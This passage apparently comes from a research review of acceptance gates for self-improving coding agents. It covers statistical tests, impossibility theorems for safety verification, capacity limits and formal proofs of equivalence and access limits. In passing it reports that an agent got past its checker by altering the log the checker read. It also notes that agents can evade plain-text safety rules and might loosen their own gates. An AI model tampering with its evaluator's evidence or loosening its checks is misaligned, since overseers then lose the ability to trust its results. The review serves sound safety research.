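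The proof also needs an assumption about reused data. Each round tests a candidate on up to 40 examples from the same pool of 200, and the system uses earlier results to design later candidates, so a candidate may do better on familiar examples than on new ones. Gao and colleagues assume that this effect is small, but they don't offer a way to check that from data. With their settings, the assumption requires that a candidate that is truly at least 10 points worse than the incumbent still look at least 8 points worse, on average, on reused examples. The correction for reuse seems to matter in practice. On one benchmark, the share of accepted changes that did not help was 23% without it and 10% with it.

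The researchers compared five gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models. The figures below are averages over the six pairs of benchmark and model, with five runs of each.

| Gate | Accepted changes that did not help | Helpful candidates accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 points |
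| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 points |

TRUST reduced the measured share of accepted changes that did not help from 45.59% to 2.78%. The proof guarantees much less, because it allows an average of 30% of accepted changes to lose 10 points or more. Wu and colleagues warn that a gate with such a tolerance can let small losses accumulate. This hardly happened with TRUST in Gao and colleagues' runs, where its largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5 points for the greedy gate.

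False acceptances harmed the final result less than might be expected from how many there were. The greedy gate finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST on average and did better in two of the six combinations, because it also accepted far more of the helpful candidates. All the runs started from an agent with planted weaknesses, so some large improvements were available under every gate. The gates might rank differently in a search for many small gains.

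The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes across all their runs, even though Gao and colleagues gave them a total error budget of 50%. With 40 examples, the Hoeffding test requires a measured gain of more than 32 points on the first attempt and 47 on the tenth.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, reports a similar result for SEA, a coding system that includes a gate based on the Statistical Gödel Machine. In a test on 52 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent in use never changed. It still solved 36 tasks, 7 more than in a control run, and Sengupta attributes the difference to chance. The full system solved 34 tasks, so its reported gain of 5 over the control is smaller than the 7-task difference that apparently arose by chance.

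The full system ran without the gate because the gate took too long. A round with the gate lasted about 90 minutes, while all the other components together took about 7. Sengupta also does not prove that the error limit holds when an agent's edits change the data used to test it.

### Where would a gate fit in an archive system?

These gates protect a single current version. An archive keeps the parent when it adds the child, so accepting a worse child by mistake wastes some attempts but leaves the better parent available.

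The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents also limits the waste, because it lowers an agent's weight as the agent produces working children. An agent that truly solves 40% of tasks but scores 55% by luck initially gets 2.3 times the weight it should. Once it has two working children, its weight is lower than that of an agent with no working children and an accurate score of 40%.

Wu and colleagues point out that going back to an earlier version does not recover the resources already used or the opportunities that a different path would have offered. But strict testing uses resources too. The 102,000 agent runs that the simple formula requires for a 2-point gain would be enough to test about 1,700 new agents on 60 tasks each.

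Requiring each new version to pass a test for improvement before it enters the archive would defeat the archive's purpose, because even a perfect test would reject stepping stones such as version B in the three-version example.

There is a better case for testing safety before an agent becomes a parent, because language models in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiment often failed to repair unsafe programs. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a search that keeps every tested scaffold in its tree but lets only sufficiently useful ones become parents. A similar rule for safety would keep the full record without building on unsafe versions. For performance, a gradual preference probably works better than a pass mark, because weak agents sometimes have strong descendants.

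A strict gate is most useful when someone picks an agent from the archive to replace the one in use. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes that archives also select agents by their measured scores, so the chosen agent may have overfitted to the test tasks. The decision again compares a candidate with a single incumbent, and it requires one test per release instead of one per edit.

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by 30 points on SWE-bench. To detect a gain of that size with a 5% error limit and 80% power, the simple formula requires about 200 pairs. The search left 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks unused, which would have been enough. Running both agents on 200 of them would have cost about $2,300, roughly a tenth of the cost of the search. Detecting a final gain of only 2 points would require about 45,000 pairs, or fewer with a more sensitive test.

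*CARE* (2026) describes a gate of this kind for customer-service agents. A candidate must score at least as well as the deployed version, do so again in a live comparison, and receive human approval. The old version stays available as a fallback. Reverting to it can restore the software, but not things like customer records that a faulty agent has deleted.

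## Which guarantees are out of reach, and which can still be proved?

A gate with a fixed error budget becomes stricter with every attempt. It misses some improvements over a few dozen changes, and in an open-ended search that runs indefinitely, it might stop accepting changes altogether. Work from 2025 and 2026 identifies conditions under which this happens. Narrower guarantees, such as a proof that new code gives the same results as the old, avoid the problem by covering only part of what a change does.

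### Limited risk and endless progress

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a gate that judges an endless series of changes. Let δₙ be the probability that it accepts the n-th change if that change is unsafe, and aₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The gate should satisfy

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … < ∞ and a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … = ∞

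If the total risk is finite, the system has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change. If the sum of the aₙ is infinite, the gate does not gradually close to safe changes.

No gate can do both under the following conditions:

- Every result that a safe change can produce could also come from an unsafe one, and the odds do not differ too extremely.
- The evidence is equally informative throughout the run.
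- The risk δₙ shrinks at least as fast as c/nᵖ, for some constant c and some p greater than 1.

The proof uses the inequality aₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, where C is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. This means that when the evidence for safe and unsafe changes overlaps, a gate can reject more unsafe changes only by also rejecting more safe ones. For example, if δₙ = 1/n² and β = 0.75, then aₙ is at most C/n^1.5, so the sum of aₙ over all n is finite.

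The Statistical Gödel Machine's allowances, which shrink like 1/k², are in this range. With the slower schedule δₙ = 1/(n ln² n), the total risk is still finite, but the best possible gate can in principle go on accepting safe changes forever.

Progress may still be slow. If the evidence follows a normal distribution, the largest number of safe changes a gate can expect to accept out of N is

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

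where B is the total risk, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Δ is the distance between the average results of safe and unsafe changes, in standard deviations. The table uses B = 1.

| Safe changes proposed | Accepted at most, Δ = 1 | Accepted at most, Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 40,000 |

Scrivens emphasises figures like those in the middle column, but the right-hand column shows how much depends on the quality of the evidence. If the evidence is an average over independent tests, running nine times as many tests raises Δ from 1 to 3. If the number of tests keeps growing during the run, the evidence becomes more informative and the impossibility proof no longer applies.

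The theorem also assumes continuous changes, such as small adjustments to a model's weights, so it may not apply to discrete changes, such as edits to a scaffold's code. Test scores of good and bad scaffolds can overlap in much the same way, but the theorem does not directly show that a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine must either stall or accept unbounded risk.

The experiments in Scrivens's *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) are even further from coding agents. The paper tested eighteen gates on changes to a small neural network that steered a simulated robot around obstacles, and none met both requirements. One accepted 42% of the safe changes and 37% of the unsafe ones. Another rejected everything after step 42. Most gates used the network's weights or a few summary features, which are much weaker evidence than watching the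 robot move. Two of three other methods accepted no unsafe changes once they could run the full safety simulation.

### Proving that a small change is safe

A gate that accepts only what it can prove safe has δₙ = 0, so the trade-off disappears. In the robot example, a known controller never brought the robot closer than 0.326 units to an obstacle. Scrivens estimated that changing the controller's weights by a distance d shifts the robot's path by at most 44.57 × d. Any controller whose weights are within 0.326/44.57 ≈ 0.0073 of the original's should therefore be safe. The gate only has to measure the distance between the two sets of weights, which takes 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for the simulation. In one run, it accepted all 500 small changes without an error.

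The 44.57 figure came from sampled changes plus a safety factor, so it is not proven. A mathematically derived bound for a controller of the same size was about three times larger, which makes the safe region smaller. The guarantee also covers only the 100 routes in the simulation.

The sum of the aₙ counts safe changes, whether or not they improve the system. A gate can accept endless tiny changes inside one small region while the system hardly gets better. The best controllers found inside the region improved performance by about 3%. Each time the search goes further, the system has to move to a new controller and repeat the full simulation, which takes a lot of computation.

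### When a budget runs out of evidence

Wu and colleagues prove a narrower result about gates that divide an error budget across attempts. Suppose the error allowances αₖ add up to at most δ, and every possible set of test results is at most C times as likely for a real improvement as for a change with no effect. Then a real improvement passes attempt k with probability at most Cαₖ. The expected number of acceptances in an endless run is at most Cδ, so the probability of infinitely many is zero.

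If each attempt uses N new tests that come out either for or against the candidate, C is 2ᴺ. With 8 tests and a budget of 5%, the gate accepts at most 256 × 0.05 = 12.8 changes on average, however long it runs. With 512 tests, the bound exceeds 10¹⁵², which is too large to limit any real system.

Wu and colleagues warn that controlling errors over a whole run does not by itself imply that improvement must stop. Their result depends on a fixed limit on how informative each attempt can be, and a gate can avoid that limit by collecting more evidence as the run continues. The extra testing is modest. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, detecting a 10-point gain with 80% probability takes about 2,000 paired tests at the first attempt, 5,800 at the thousandth and 9,300 at the millionth.

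Gains must shrink as a benchmark score approaches 100%, however, and small gains are the expensive ones to detect.

### How close to perfect can a gate work?

Cai and colleagues study this problem for scaffolds, in a paper first titled *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*. They divide a candidate's effect into what it gains on tasks the current agent fails and what it changes on tasks the agent already solves. Let Z be the current failure rate and d the largest average change the gate allows on solved tasks. Adoption is sure to help if

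gain from failed tasks > (1 − Z) × d

with the gain measured in points of overall score. If the agent fails 40% of its tasks and d is 5 points, the repairs must add more than 3 points. A real gate also has to allow for errors in its estimates.

Above a certain score, this rule rejects every candidate, including those that break nothing. For example, an agent that already solves 96% of its tasks can gain at most 4 points, but the rule allows for a possible loss of 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points. Cai and colleagues give another rule that measures each candidate's actual losses and can accept candidates above that score. In the worst case, however, the number of runs needed still grows at least in inverse proportion to the distance from a perfect score.

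A gate also cannot accept a change that the search never proposes. If 2% of proposals qualify and each round produces 10, the chance of adopting a qualified one is at most 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18% per round. In a test on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming, three methods generated 288 proposals, and the gate, which had 48 tasks for each set of proposals, accepted two. Later repeated runs suggested that between 26% and 39% of each method's proposals met the target, though with wide uncertainty.

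The target allowed large changes on solved tasks, so meeting it did not guarantee an overall gain. But fresh runs confirmed that one rejected proposal had improved the score on the evaluation tasks by at least 5.6 points. In this experiment, the search seems to have been limited more by a lack of evidence than by a lack of good ideas.

Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which accepting an improvement leaves no further qualifying change within reach. With an archive, the search could return to the parent and try another route.

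### Can a learner outgrow its data?

Reliable gates do not help if an agent becomes so flexible that it can fit any set of results. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a learner that uses a polynomial to separate two classes of points on a line. A degree-4 polynomial can match any labels on five points, even random ones. If the learner keeps raising the degree to improve the fit, it can eventually match any finite dataset without learning anything about how to classify new points.

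Their measure of flexibility, or capacity, is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which a family of predictors can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1.

The main theorem concerns a strong guarantee, that a learner with enough data will come close to the best predictor in its family, whatever distribution the data come from. A self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all predictors it could ever reach has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough. If a million versions each contain one fixed predictor, no single version has any flexibility, but a learner that chooses among them can fit many patterns.

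In this framework, the agent changes itself only after proving that the change raises its utility. The proof does not protect against overfitting, because this utility may depend only on the evidence at hand. A Gödel machine's utility includes future reward, so it would reflect the harm from overfitting, but this also makes the proof much harder to find.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a rule with two gates:

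- **Validation:** the new predictor's error on separate validation data must be lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε covers the largest likely gap between measured and true error anywhere in the permitted family, and τ is the required improvement.
- **Capacity:** the new version must belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with a capacity of at most K(m) for m training examples.

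With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of changes. For example, if the initial error is 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

Such a rule conflicts with open-ended search, which is meant to keep reaching new kinds of solution. Designers could raise the cap as more data arrive, but they would then have separate guarantees instead of one that covers the whole run. They would also have to stop the agent from loosening the gates.

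Under the theorem, an uncapped search loses its worst-case guarantee, but it will not necessarily fail. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that large neural networks often perform far better than such guarantees suggest. Any real scaffold also has bounded capacity, because it has to fit in memory. There are roughly 2^800,000 possible scaffolds of up to 100 kilobytes, which keeps the capacity below about 800,000. This bound satisfies the theorem's condition, but it is too large to give a useful guarantee on a benchmark of 500 tasks.

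An archive search can also avoid the capacity limit by testing the final agent on held-out tasks, which give a valid score however flexible the search was. The limit matters for scores on tasks that the search uses repeatedly.

### What a proof can still cover

General proofs about safety also face limits. The 2026 paper *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* connects Rice's theorem to the question of whether a safety property will survive the next self-modification. According to the paper, practical methods must give up the freedom to make any change, a limit on checking time, or an exact guarantee.

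Partial proofs usually require limiting which changes a system can make. The impossibility result of Moser and colleagues does not rule out such proofs. Their counterexample is a program that runs the gate on its own code, then fails its task if the gate would accept it and succeeds if the gate would reject it. A gate that rejects every program it cannot prove to be an improvement will reject this one, so it misses an improvement but makes no false acceptance.

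One useful property to prove is equivalence, meaning that new code returns the same result as the old code for every input. No procedure can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs. Lu explains that if two programs differ, trying one input after another will eventually reveal it, but if they are equivalent, the search never ends. In particular cases, a proof can replace that search.

Other proofs limit what new code can do without determining its exact results. A type checker can show that a tool always returns a list of file names. A resource proof can show that a loop ends within a certain number of steps. A proof about access rights can show that no operation available to the agent writes to the scoring program, which would support the Statistical Gödel Machine's assumption that its evaluator is protected. The evidence that the program reads must be protected too, since agent 114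 got past its checker by changing only the log that the checker read.

Formal limits on self-modifying scaffolds are still mostly a plan. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) lists formal limits on authority and budgets among the open research directions, because agents can easily get around safety rules written as plain text.

There are more examples of such proofs for other software:

- *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for the numerical settings of controllers. Each design comes with a certificate that a small proof-checking program verifies exactly. Some certificates rewrite an expression as a sum of squares, which shows that it can never be negative. The search adjusts numbers in a fixed design and does not write new code.
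- *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes a language model that rewrites programs to delay calculations until their results are needed, with formal verification of the changes.
- *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation* (2026), from SRI International, applies verified code generation to data from medical devices.
- *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) cites work on a verified compiler that uses Lean and the coding agent Claude Code, and a Lean verification of Ryu, an algorithm that converts floating-point numbers to text.

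The compiler example also shows why proofs do not replace tests. On average, the model's programs took almost twice as long to run as those from Wyvern, an existing optimiser, and only 9.8% of the benchmarks ran faster. The model tended to make the same changes as Wyvern or fewer. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* attributes this to training under verification, so requiring proof can make a search too cautious.

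### Proof for constraints, tests for performance

An archive system could admit only versions proved to satisfy certain constraints, and use test scores to help choose which of them become parents. A requirement for better performance would exclude a stepping stone such as version B, but this system would admit it as long as it broke no constraint.

The two kinds of evidence might work together on a single change to the coding agent's editing tool, which will not replace text that appears more than once in a file. Suppose the tool's original routine counts every match and then checks whether the total is 1. The agent proposes a routine that stops as soon as it finds a second match.

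Let c be the old routine's count after reading part of the file, and m the new routine's count. The proof shows that m always equals the smaller of c and 2:

1. Both counts start at 0, so the statement holds at the beginning.
2. If the next position is not a match, neither count changes.
3. If it is a match, both counts go up by 1, except that m stops at 2. The statement still holds.
4. At the end of the file, m is 1 exactly when c is 1. If the new routine stops early, c has already reached 2 and can never return to 1.

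Both routines therefore give the same answer for every file and every search text. A proof assistant such as Lean can check this argument, whereas tests could only sample the possible files.

The proof doesn't show that the new routine is faster. When the text appears only once, both routines read the whole file, and the new one does slightly more work at each match. The system therefore replays tool calls from earlier tasks and times both routines in random order. Suppose the new one is faster in 27 of 30 paired runs. If the two were equally fast, a result at least this favourable would have a probability of about 4 in a million.

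The proof also removes the test that takes the most computation. Because the language model receives the same answer from either routine, the gate does not need tens of thousands of paired runs to check for a small drop in the agent's success rate. It only has to measure timing, which takes little computation.

### Do the provable properties matter?

The gain in this example may be trivial. If the routine takes 3 seconds of a 10-minute task, halving its time saves 0.25% of the total. A provably equivalent version also keeps the original's mistakes. If the original routine missed overlapping matches, it would count "aa" only once in "aaa" and allow an ambiguous replacement, and the faster version would do the same. Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came from tools and procedures that changed what the agent did, and an equivalence proof cannot justify such changes.

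A similar objection applies to safety. People want an agent to refuse harmful requests and report its work honestly, but nobody has a formal definition of either that would cover a general coding agent. A formal stand-in can be misleading. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which every step raises a score based on limited testing but lowers the true score, so proving that the limited score rose would not show that the true score had risen.

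Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe whole. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues that safety analysis must track how memory, instructions and tools interact, even when a system updates them separately. For example, a stored note might describe a folder as temporary, an instruction might tell the agent to clear temporary folders, and a tool might delete files. Each could pass its own check, but together they could delete a user's work. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* lists validating such combined behaviour as an open problem.

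Limits on an agent's access can be proved without defining good behaviour. For example, a proof that the agent's process cannot write outside one folder holds whatever the language model produces, so it covers rare failures that a benchmark would probably miss. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible and ensuring that newly created capabilities do not come with new authority.

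This reply works only for harm that requires access the agent does not have. A coding agent needs permission to edit code, and a proof that it edits only the right project does not rule out its adding a security flaw there.
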